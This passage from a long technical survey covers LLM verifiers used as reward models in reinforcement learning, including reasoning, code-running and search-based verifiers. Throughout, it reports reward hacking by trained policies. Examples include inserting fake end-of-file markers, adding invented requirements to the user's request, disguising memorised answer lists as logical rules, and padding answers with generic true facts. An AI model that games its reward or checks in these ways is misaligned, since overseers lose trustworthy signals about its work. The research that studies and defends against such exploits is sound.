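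It is therefore unclear whether reasoning moved the scaling limit in these runs. The slow improvement before the sudden rise may have been real, but the gold reward can't show where real improvement stopped. The comparison is clearer for the smallest reasoning verifier, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Policies trained against it reached a higher peak and then declined less than policies trained against a verifier of the same size without reasoning.

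### Imitated reasoning and longer reasoning

Liu and colleagues then changed the design of the verifiers to find out what had caused the difference. The table shows how closely each verifier agreed with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Verifier | Agreement | Scores from gpt-oss-120b during policy training |
|---|---|---|
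| 4B, imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose very high |
| 8B, imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose very high |
| 4B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Fell |

The 14-billion-parameter verifier agreed with gpt-oss-120b more often than the four-billion-parameter reasoning verifier did, yet policies trained against it scored far worse when gpt-oss-120b graded them. The two four-billion-parameter verifiers agreed with gpt-oss-120b at almost the same rate, but the policies trained against them had opposite outcomes.

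Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reasoning of the gold model, gpt-oss-120b, gives a verifier finer guidance than scores alone. But a verifier that imitates this reasoning may also inherit gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, in which case a policy that learns to fool the verifier will fool gpt-oss-120b too. A verifier that develops its own reasoning has blind spots that gpt-oss-120b doesn't share, so gpt-oss-120b can detect when a policy exploits them. If this explanation is right, imitation partly hid exploitation instead of preventing it. Both explanations could be true, and human grades during training would help separate them.

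Longer reasoning also led to higher gold scores. Liu and colleagues trained eight-billion-parameter verifiers to imitate reasoning of three lengths, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens. The verifiers' agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Policies quickly got high scores from the 43-token verifier and exploited it more severely than the 200-token one. The 982-token verifier produced the highest gold scores, but in those runs the policies learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b.

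Having the verifier compare answers in pairs didn't help either. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. A reasoning verifier picked the same winner as gpt-oss-120b in 94.8% of pairs, compared with 90.0% without reasoning. The Llama policy trained against it scored 90.8% on creative writing in Arena-Hard and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to o3's 86.8%. The policy learned to insert fake end-of-file markers and to supplement the user's request with requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's and marked the other answer down.

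### A conflicting result from short stories

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they trained policies to write stories. Their reasoning verifiers were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but verifiers without reasoning trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. On average, the best policies trained against verifiers without reasoning were 126 rating points ahead, and they lost 60 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained against reasoning verifiers.

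The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning verifiers by reinforcement alone, a method that also worked badly for Liu and colleagues. In both studies, the more successful verifiers resembled the gold model. Liu and colleagues' gold model reasoned, and their best verifiers had copied its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' gold model answered without reasoning, as did their best verifiers. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that preferences shared between the verifiers and the gold model could explain part of their result. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those from policies trained without reasoning 42 times, nearly a tie.

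A policy with a high gold score could still write repetitive stories. In one run against a verifier without reasoning, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak began with the same line.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, also found no consistent benefit from having the verifier explain first. They trained small policies on medical and scientific questions and varied whether the verifier wrote its explanation before its verdict, after it, or not at all. Explaining afterwards gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. They suggest that when a weak verifier writes a bad explanation first, the explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. This may be right, but it doesn't account for why explaining afterwards also beat giving no explanation, since text written after the verdict can't change it. The instruction to explain may have affected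 the verdict, or some of the small differences may be noise.

### Finer scores and repeated grades

Developers can also get more out of a verifier without retraining it. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, combined three ways of doing this in one formula:

$$R = \text{mean over all } c, k \text{ of } s_{ck}, \qquad \text{where } s_{ck} = \sum_{g} g \cdot P_{ck}(g)$$

Here $P_{ck}(g)$ is the probability that the verifier gives the answer a score of g when it grades criterion c for the k-th time. The final score R is the average over all criteria and repeated grades.

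The sum over g replaces the most likely score with the average of all scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the verifier gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another answer a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. An ordinary verifier would usually score both as 4, but the weighted averages are 4.4 and 4.1, so the first answer ranks higher.

Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks, where tests had already established which attempts succeeded:

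| Change | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 20 score levels | 73.1% to 77.5% |
| From 1 to 16 repeated grades | 74.7% to 77.5% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2–76.4% to 78.3% |

These gains are modest but useful for choosing between finished answers. With five attempts per task, Kwok and colleagues' method raised the success rate on the benchmark from 83.1% to 86.5%. Choosing perfectly among the attempts would have raised it to 92.1%.

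Finer scores can turn ties into wrong rankings, a drawback that the averages don't show. In one task, two agents sped up a database query, but only one checked properly that the new query returned the same results. Over 100 gradings, an ordinary verifier with a five-point scale preferred that agent 12 times and scored the two equally 88 times. With weighted averages and 20 score levels, the verifier preferred the right agent 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. A tie gives the policy no training signal between the two attempts, but a wrong ranking trains it toward the worse one.

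Kwok and colleagues also used their verifier's scores in reinforcement learning, and the policies learned somewhat faster. But they added the scores to a reward for true success, which was determined by an answer key in mathematics and a simulator in robotics. A policy that fooled the verifier still lost reward for failing the task, so these experiments don't show how reliable the verifier would be if its scores were the only reward.

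### Why gains on fixed answers may not last

Averaging repeated grades reduces random errors but leaves systematic ones, which training exploits. Suppose one answer deserves a 6 and another a 4, but the worse answer contains an invented citation that adds 3 points to every grade. Individual grades also have random error with a standard deviation of 2. With one grade each, the worse answer scores higher 64% of the time. With 16 grades each, it scores higher 92% of the time, because averaging removes most of the noise that sometimes let the better answer win.

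In a test on honest answers, the same change raises the verifier's chance of ranking a 6 above a 5 from 64% to 92%. A developer would see a large gain in accuracy and miss that the exploit now earns its reward more reliably.

Reducing noise is still useful. Arunkumar and colleagues tested flawed verifiers on access-control explanations. Repeated grading would help the one that randomly misread which features an explanation cited, but not the one that ignored padding, because that verifier gave the same inflated score every time. Kwok and colleagues also note that averaging leaves bias unchanged, and they saw diminishing returns on hard examples.

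Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a verifier separates the answers in a group, and GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, the policies did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b as the verifier, they did better in seven of eight, even though the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested. The ratings produced fewer ties, so the policy could learn from more groups.

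An accurate verifier can lose the ability to distinguish between answers as the policy improves. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter verifier that was highly accurate on fixed answers. After 800 updates, it gave nearly identical scores to all four answers in each of the eight groups examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter verifier of the same type kept more variation in its scores and trained the better policy.

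A fixed test contains few of the answers that the policy will later learn to write. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments with planted flaws, the prediction that less accurate verifiers would be exploited more scored 0.379, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure called exposure, which also accounts for how often the policy produces each flaw, scored 0.974. A larger or slower verifier therefore helps to the extent that it rejects the flaws the policy produces, and a developer has to measure that separately from accuracy on a fixed test.

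### What the extra grading costs

A verifier has to grade every answer the policy writes, so the compute it needs grows with the length of the training run. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policy's answers could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and the best verifier wrote about 982 tokens of reasoning for each one. The verifier ran on 32 GPUs for 120 hours, so grading alone took 3,840 GPU-hours.

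Grading each answer 16 times would take more than 61,000 processor-hours if compute rose in proportion to the number of grades. Raychev and colleagues found that majority votes over 5 or 16 judgements made their reasoning verifiers only slightly more accurate, and chose to use a single judgement for each order of the two stories during training.

Comparing answers in pairs takes a lot of compute because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. A group of eight answers needs eight individual grades but 28 pairwise comparisons. Liu and colleagues' training took about six times as long with pairs as with individual grades. Kwok and colleagues make fewer comparisons by running a short preliminary round and then comparing every answer only with a few of the leaders. For 20 answers and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190, but the method saves much less for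 small groups.

Mahmoud and colleagues point out that cost is one reason developers still use weak verifiers. None of these experiments compared a larger verifier, longer reasoning and repeated grading at equal cost during training, so they don't show which is the best use of a fixed budget.

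## Verifiers that run code or inspect the environment

A verifier that reasons for longer still works from the prompt, the answer and its own memory. If it miscounts the words in a summary, counting again may produce the same mistake. A tool-using verifier can count them with a program, whose result doesn't depend on how convincing the answer sounds. This section covers code interpreters and live software. Search engines raise separate problems because the pages they return may be wrong.

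### One grading episode

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen et al., 2025) describes TIR-Judge, a verifier that can write and run Python. In one example, the verifier has to choose between two attempts at a letter to a friend who has moved away. The prompt requires the letter to be entirely in capitals and to contain the letter O at least 40 times.

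The verifier first picks out two requirements that a program can test, the use of capitals and the number of Os. It then writes a few lines of code that compare each letter with an all-capitals copy of itself and count the Os. An interpreter outside the model runs the code and returns the results. Letter A is all in capitals and has 58 Os, while letter B has 60 Os but some lower-case text. After reading these results, the verifier chooses A.

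Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge was trained from, did the same task without tools. It counted 23 Os in letter A and 20 in letter B, decided that both had failed, and then preferred B for having more Os.

The program checked the capitals and the count, but it did not test whether the friend would enjoy the letter. A letter that ended with a row of 40 Os would also have passed.

Running code is a good way to check arithmetic, such as a dose calculated from a patient's weight. It can also show what a program does on a particular input, though rarely on every input, and whether a system is in the right state, such as whether a file contains the requested changes. The verifier still has to decide which claims matter, write code that actually tests them, and turn the results into a grade. A treatment plan may recommend the wrong drug even if the dose is calculated correctly, and an essay may contain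 few claims that code can check.

### Learning when to run code

Tool access alone barely helped the models Xu and colleagues tested, and sometimes made them worse. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B ranked the better answer higher. PPE Correctness consists mostly of mathematics, science and coding questions, and IFBench tests whether answers follow instructions.

| Test | No tools | Python, no training | Python, after training |
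|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, comparing two answers | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| PPE Correctness, scoring one answer at a time | 61.1% | 56.7% | 70.3% |
| IFBench, scoring one answer at a time | 55.9% | 27.1% | 66.8% |

The 27.1% is far below chance, so many of those gradings probably ended without a usable score. Xu and colleagues saw a related problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sometimes made so many tool calls that it never reached a verdict.

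They trained TIR-Judge by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 examples in which the better answer was already known, with this reward:

$$R = R_c \times \left(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\right)$$

Here $R_c$ is 1 if the verifier prefers the right answer and 0 otherwise. $R_t$ is 1 if its code runs without errors and it makes no more than three tool calls. $R_f$ is 1 if its output has the required format. A right choice with clean code earns 1, a right choice with code that crashes earns 0.1, and a wrong choice earns 0 regardless of the code. On prompts about safety or general helpfulness, the format reward also requires the verifier to run no code, which teaches it not to use the tool where code is unlikely to help.

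To separate the effect of tools from that of training, Xu and colleagues trained a second verifier on the same data with code execution turned off. The version with tools was more accurate on reasoning and instruction-following, while the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety. On a test of choosing the best of several answers, the eight-billion-parameter TIR-Judge beat Claude Opus 4 in mathematics (84.1% to 74.9%). It lost on factual questions (64.8% to 82.7%), where a Python interpreter can't look up facts that the model doesn't know.

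All these tests used fixed answers. Xu and colleagues also had TIR-Judge pick the best of several answers from other models, and it did better than a reasoning verifier without tools. They left training a policy against TIR-Judge to future work.

### How much of the gain comes from the tool

A tool-using verifier usually also follows a more careful procedure than an ordinary one, and the procedure may account for much of its advantage. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of the tools and the procedure separately in *AgentV-RL*. Their verifier lists what it needs to check, works through the list with up to three Python calls, and then gives a verdict. It does this twice, once forwards from the problem to the answer and once backwards from the answer to the conditions that must hold for the answer to be right.

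In one of their backward checks, the problem is to find a + b, given that the product of 3t² + 5t + a and 4t² + bt − 2 is 12t⁴ + 26t³ − 8t² − 16t + 6. The answer under review was 5/2, from a = −3 and b = 11/2. The verifier identified the answer's expansion of the product as a step this result depended on, and redid the expansion in Python. The coefficient of t came out as ab − 10, where the answer had −2a − 4b + 10.

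A faulty step doesn't always lead to a wrong result, so the verifier also tested the result. The coefficient of t³ is 3b + 20, which must equal 26, but with b = 11/2 it equals 36.5, so the verifier rejected the answer. The correct values are −3 and 2. The verifier found the contradiction by following its plan and used Python only for the multiplication.

Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier to imitate 15,000 grading episodes that had reached the right verdict, and then used GRPO on another 50,000 examples, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They then had it choose among 128 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions:

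| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Original four-billion-parameter model | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| Structured checking without Python | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| Structured checking with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

Structured checking brought 5.0 of the 6.6 points gained on MATH500 and 3.1 of the 5.5 on Gaokao2023. Python added the rest, which on MATH500 was 1.6 points, or eight of the 500 problems. But when the verifier chose among only 32 answers on Gaokao2023, structured checking without Python was no better than the original model, and Python accounted for the whole gain. Some of the gain attributed to structured checking in the table may also come from training, since the same procedure without training improved on the original model by at most 2.6 points on Gaokao2023.

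The full procedure used 8,349 tokens per answer instead of 2,560 and took 323 seconds instead of 119. It averaged only 1.6 Python calls per answer, so most of the extra tokens and time went to reasoning.

The answers came from a single fixed model, but choosing among more of them is a mild form of optimisation. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 73.8% with 32 answers to 79.0% with 128, whereas with one older reward model it fell from 36.0% to 31.0%. The rise is a good sign, but choosing the best of 128 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 3.9, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further.

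### Paying for evidence instead of verdicts

A verifier trained by reinforcement learning has its own reward, which it can exploit. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in the training of Arbiter, a verifier for competitive programming. Arbiter is given a problem and a program and has to judge whether the program is correct. It can run its own tests, but it never sees the official tests or a reference solution.

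In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the verifier only for correct verdicts. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one, and the share of gradings with no tool calls rose from 45% to more than 70%. This is probably because 85% of the training programs were faulty. A verifier that labels every program faulty would be right 85% of the time, so running tests adds little to its reward.

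Deng and colleagues therefore moved most of the reward to producing an input on which the program fails, which Arbiter can't do by guessing. When Arbiter rejects a program, it must also submit a short script that generates such an input. A separate system, whose results Arbiter doesn't see, runs the script, checks that the input obeys the problem's rules, and compares the program's behaviour with that of a model solution.

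| What Arbiter does with a faulty program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Says that it is faulty | 0.05 |
| Submits a script that runs | 0.05 |
| Produces a legal input | 0.10 |
| Produces an input that breaks the program | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

A correct program has no input that exposes a fault, so Arbiter gets the full reward of 1 just for accepting it. The scheme rewards evidence of faults but can't require evidence of correctness, so a lucky guess that a program is correct also gets the full reward.

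Arbiter has 35 billion parameters. The model it was trained from broke 16.1% of the faulty programs in two benchmarks without tools and 40.6% with them. Training raised this to 62.7%. It also raised the tool-using model's verdict accuracy on programs from a 2026 contest series from 71.4% to 87.4%.

In one of its successes, Arbiter found a fault in a program that had passed every official test. It first ran 2,000 small random cases, which produced no wrong answers. It then read the code for running-time problems and found a loop whose number of steps was the square of the number of identical entries in the input. To prove the fault, Arbiter wrote a script that made all 200,000 entries identical and ran the program on that input. The program needed 40 billion steps and ran out of time.

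Whether a counterexample works is also a reasonable guide to whether Arbiter diagnosed the fault correctly. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of its written diagnoses and judged 83% correct. Among programs that compiled, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses that came with one, compared with 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones.

Arbiter graded only programs from models that weren't being trained on its verdicts. It was very good at choosing among them. Given sets of 64 programs by a 30-billion-parameter model, it chose a correct one 82.6% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 66.2% for random choice and 86.3% for perfect choice. But its false-positive rate depended heavily on which model had written the programs. When two models revised their programs using Arbiter's feedback, it accepted 9.7% of the faulty programs from the model that got more programs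 right and 2.7% of those from the other. On a set of faulty programs that had passed the standard tests, it accepted about 17%.

Deng and colleagues tried an extra penalty for accepting faulty programs. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that Arbiter accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out. That makes sense for choosing among finished programs, where rejecting a correct one is a serious error. A developer who used Arbiter as a reward might prefer the stricter version, since accepting a faulty program trains the policy to write more programs like it.

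Arbiter wrote between 35,000 and 47,000 tokens per program, around 40 times as many as the longest-reasoning verifier in Liu and colleagues' experiments. At market prices for a model of its size, this output cost less than half a cent per program. At that rate, grading the 936,000 answers in one pass over Liu and colleagues' prompts would cost about $4,200, excluding the cost of reading the programs and running the tests. For a small verifier, waiting time is therefore a bigger obstacle than price.

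### Inspecting a live environment

Some policies edit slides, change settings or move files on a computer instead of writing an answer, and a screenshot may not show whether they succeeded. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier that can inspect the software directly. One model, the Judge, lists the conditions for success and marks each as met, violated or unresolved. If any are unresolved and none is violated, a second model, the Probe, clicks through the software to collect evidence, for at most two rounds. Of the two models, only the Judge is trained.

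Results depend heavily on what the Judge requests. One task required speaker notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the Judge, requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained Judge requested that the Probe find a slide without notes, and finding one was enough to show that the requirement had not been met.

Wang and colleagues can check each finished task only once during training, because probing changes the state of the computer and repeating the policy's actions may not recreate it. This rules out GRPO's comparisons within a group, so they compared the Judge's rewards across different finished tasks instead. They also had to teach it when a probe is worth the trouble:

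| Verdict | Without probing | With probing |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

An unresolved verdict earns a reward of −1. If the Judge would be right with probability p from the screenshots alone and q after probing, its expected reward is 1.7p − 0.7 without a probe and q − 0.3 with one. If a probe would settle the question for certain, probing gives a higher expected reward whenever the Judge is less than about 82% likely to be right without it.

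The trained four-billion-parameter Judge agreed with exact programmatic checks in 74.1% of cases, averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks. The same model without training agreed in 69.6%, and GPT-5.4 with examples in 68.7%. On desktop tasks, the only kind it trained on, the Judge agreed in 82.0% of cases, about the same as GPT-5.4's 81.4%, but used 57% fewer Probe tokens. Without probing, the trained Judge's agreement on these tasks was only 74.1%. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Probe with a four-billion-parameter one made no measurable difference. On web tasks, agreement was only 62.8%, which is a poor basis for a reward.

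Wang and colleagues then froze the verifier and trained a policy against it on 206 desktop tasks. Before training, the policy solved 123 of 280 test tasks in at least one of four attempts. After training, it solved 132 with VeriCUA as the verifier, 128 with an untrained Judge, and 127 with a verifier that saw only screenshots. VeriCUA did best, as one would hope, but a difference of four or five tasks could be chance.

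During this run, VeriCUA agreed with the exact checks 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the untrained Judge in its own run. Its false-negative rate (successful attempts wrongly failed) was 4.6%, and it left 0.4% of cases unresolved. Together these account for at most 5 of the 18.6 points of disagreement, so at least 13% of all attempts must have been failures that the verifier rewarded.

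The run also provides little evidence about tools, because the trained Judge attempted a probe only 4.3% of the time. Nearly all of the policy's reward came from a model looking at screenshots. The Judge was the only one of these verifiers to grade a learning policy, since those that run code graded only answers from fixed models. Together, these results are good evidence that tools improve grading, but they don't show how much further tools let a policy train before it starts exploiting the verifier.

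### Holes in executable checks

A check that consists entirely of code can also reward the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a logical rule that distinguishes them, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car. The usual check is a program that applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether it sorts them correctly.

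Some models listed the answers instead of looking for a rule: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. The list sorts every train correctly, so the program accepts it. GPT-5 sometimes disguised its list as a rule, saying that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars, each identified by name.

Helff and colleagues caught this by renaming the trains and cars and running the check again. The rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They found such shortcuts in the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which had been trained by reinforcement learning with exact checks, and none in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which had not. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish whether that training caused the shortcuts.

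A training experiment by Helff and colleagues is more convincing. They trained two copies of the same model, one rewarded by the ordinary check and the other by the renamed version. With the ordinary check, a gap between scores on the original names and the new ones opened partway through training and kept growing. With renaming, the gap stayed close to zero. In this case, a policy trained against the ordinary check learned to exploit it, and a small change to the check removed the exploit.

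More computation for the policy led to more shortcuts. GPT-5-mini took none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium setting and 84 at the highest. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts in the benchmark's ten easier levels and 458 in its ten harder ones. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that policies exploited model verifiers only on hard problems.

Renaming works because the researchers knew that good rules don't depend on names. It wouldn't catch a long "rule" that described each eastbound train by its exact combination of cars, because renaming doesn't change those descriptions. Testing the rule on new trains probably would catch it.

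The same idea could help with parts of tasks that have no answer key. If a policy builds a financial forecast in a spreadsheet, a verifier can change the assumed growth rate and check whether the totals move, which would expose numbers that the policy typed in instead of calculating with formulas. The verifier would still have to judge whether the original growth rate was reasonable.

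## Verifiers that search for evidence

A verifier can recompute a drug dose with a Python interpreter, but to check whether the trial behind the dose took place, it has to find documents and compare them with the answer. Most searching verifiers split the answer into separate factual claims, search for documents about each claim, check whether the documents support it, and combine the results into one score.

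Each step adds its own errors. Suppose a report states that the trial enrolled 4,000 patients and halved the risk of stroke. A verifier that takes this sentence out of context may be unable to identify the trial. Its search may return another trial of the same drug, or the verifier may accept as support a page that discusses the drug and strokes but gives a smaller effect.

Combining the verdicts then makes small error rates matter more. Say one answer makes ten true claims, another makes nine true claims and a false one, and the verifier judges each claim correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it accepts all ten claims in the better answer only 60% of the time. There are two common ways to turn the verdicts into a reward:

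| Reward | Better answer scores higher | Tie | Worse answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if every claim passes, otherwise 0 | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Share of claims that pass | 70% | 23% | 7% |

The all-or-nothing rule produces fewer wrong rankings but more ties, which reduces the training signal. It also fails for long answers, since a report with 100 true claims would pass less than 1% of the time.

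### How accurate the checks are

An accuracy of 95% is optimistic for difficult material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 621 sentences from AI-written research reports. SAFE and VeriScore, two older systems that compare claims with short search snippets, were right 55.9% and 52.5% of the time. About 60% of the sentences were supported, so accepting every sentence would have been more accurate. VeriScore accepted only 37% of the supported sentences, because the evidence was often spread across a whole document.

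A general research agent reached 69.1% with the opposite fault, which is more dangerous in training. It accepted 98.9% of the supported sentences but also, judging by its reported precision, around three quarters of the unsupported ones. A larger search budget raised the agent's cost from 18 to 28 cents per claim and didn't improve its accuracy.

Huang and colleagues' own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, asks follow-up questions of each document it finds. It was right 83.4% of the time, or 87.2% with a stronger underlying model. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because experts had revised the benchmark's labels partly in response to its arguments. Even so, it accepted only 88.2% of supported sentences. If its errors were independent, it would accept ten supported sentences in a row about 28% of the time.

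DeepFact-Eval also cost $1.16 per sentence, so checking eight 100-sentence reports for a single GRPO comparison would cost $928. Checking related sentences ten at a time cut the cost to $0.21 per sentence, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

A panel of human experts grading such reports unaided would be a poor source of gold rewards. Specialists with PhD-level training correctly judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims in their own fields. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing evidence that AI verifiers had found.

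### Training against retrieved evidence

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to answer factual questions from memory while its verifier searched Google. They sped VeriScore up from two minutes per answer to less than five seconds, with 32 graphics processors for the verifier alone. Their reward was

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{preferred to the original model's answer}]$$

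where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the search results support. The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. For the third, a language model without search compares the answer with one from the original model.

The weight λ determines whether a short, cautious answer scores higher than a detailed one with a few unsupported claims. An answer with ten claims, all supported, gets 0.91 from the first term, and an answer with 36 supported claims out of 40 gets 0.88. The short answer still scores higher overall when λ is 0.01 (0.93 to 0.91), but the detailed answer scores higher when λ is 0.1 (1.24 to 1.15).

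Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with different combinations of terms, setting μ to 0.1 whenever they used the third:

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | GPT-4o preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
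| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The policy with the most accurate claims wrote the least helpful answers. It had learned to add true but general statements that had little to do with the question. When the researchers asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it called him an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. A better search engine wouldn't catch this, because the facts are true. The preference term mostly caught it, but it comes from an ordinary verifier with no search, and a policy can exploit that verifier's errors too.

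The improvement in precision is large, but the final measurements came from the original version of VeriScore, which works the same way as the training verifier and may share some of its errors. No humans checked the answers.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the claim-by-claim score with a single verdict on the whole answer:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

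The verifier checks the whole answer against the documents in one pass, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake than if it checked each claim separately. Training with this yes-or-no reward reduced the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. A VeriScore reward reduced it to 40.6%, but also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2. With the yes-or-no reward, that score barely changed (53.9).

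The policy improved mainly by making fewer claims. Its biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short trivia questions, it learned to say "I don't know" 55% of the time. When it had to guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training. The verifier's documents changed what the policy said, but it learned hardly any new facts from them, as in Yue and Vance's trivia experiments.

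This reward can't discourage empty answers, because they contradict nothing. Only the KL penalty discourages them, because the original model normally gives full answers. When the penalty was weak, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty stopped this. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guards against similar problems with separate rewards for general quality and format, plus a penalty for excessive length.

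Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if a saved copy of the policy lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability. Several of those tests had answer keys. Because the tests limited training, the results don't show how far the policy could have gone against the verifier alone.

### Long research reports

Research reports are harder still, because the writer has to find the right material as well as describe it accurately. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an eight-billion-parameter policy to search the web and scientific papers and then write a report with citations. A model scores each report against a list of criteria without searching, and another model writes those criteria from retrieved documents.

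Before training, the criteria writer receives web search results for each question. During training, it also reads the policy's attempts at the question, including the pages the policy retrieved, and proposes new criteria. Some reward useful facts that appear in only a few attempts, and others penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. The system drops new criteria that give every attempt the same score and keeps those whose scores differ most across attempts.

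Revising the criteria can catch exploits that nobody expected. In a test with a single question, the policy began writing Python code in response to a request for a literature survey. The criteria writer added a penalty for this, and the code became less common.

A smaller reward covered the citations:

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

Here $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of citations that point to a passage the policy retrieved, and $\overline{F_1}$ combines two checks, whether the cited passages support the claims and whether they are relevant to them. Turning this reward off partway through a run made little difference.

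The policy's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.6 after 1,000 updates and to 65.6 by the end of the run, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. There was no sign of an overall decline. But language models also graded the benchmarks, using criteria that people had written or checked. Shao and colleagues found that the runs with the highest training reward didn't always have the best benchmark scores, and they suspect that policies partly learn the training verifier's preferences.

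Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, make the policy record its evidence as it works. Their policy analyses tables and databases by writing code. To state a figure, it has to attach the claim to a value that its code has computed, and to draw a conclusion, it has to list the earlier claims it relies on. A verifier can then trace a conclusion back to the raw data without searching for anything. The reward adds up three parts:

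$$R = \text{share of code steps that run} + \text{average score of the inferences} + \text{score of the final answer}$$

A valid inference scores 1 and an invalid one scores −0.5. The final answer's score depends on a known correct answer, so this experiment also uses a verifiable domain as a stand-in for an unverifiable one.

Before reinforcement learning, evidence in the record supported 85.3% of the policy's claims, and its overall score was 70.4. Training with the full reward raised these figures to 87.6% and 73.7, while training with only the final-answer reward lowered them to 76.5% and 65.4. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a model rewarded only for its final answer learned to retrieve evidence and then ignore it and guess from memory.

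However, well-supported claims don't guarantee a useful answer. Jin and colleagues trained one version of their system without examples of complete tasks. Evidence supported 95.0% of that version's claims, but it scored only 6.2 on a set of table questions, compared with 73.6 for the full system.

### Learning when to stop

A searching verifier also has to decide when to stop searching. If it stops too soon, it may miss the page that refutes a claim, but every extra search takes time and money. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to make this decision. At each step, the model can search, open a page or give one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough information. It can make up to 30 searches and page visits per claim.

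The model first imitated fact-checks in which GPT-5.1 had reviewed almost every step before it ran. Wang and colleagues then used GRPO on claims that the model had failed at least once in three attempts. A correct verdict earned 1 and correct formatting 0.05. A bonus of up to 0.15 rewarded economical searching, multiplied by

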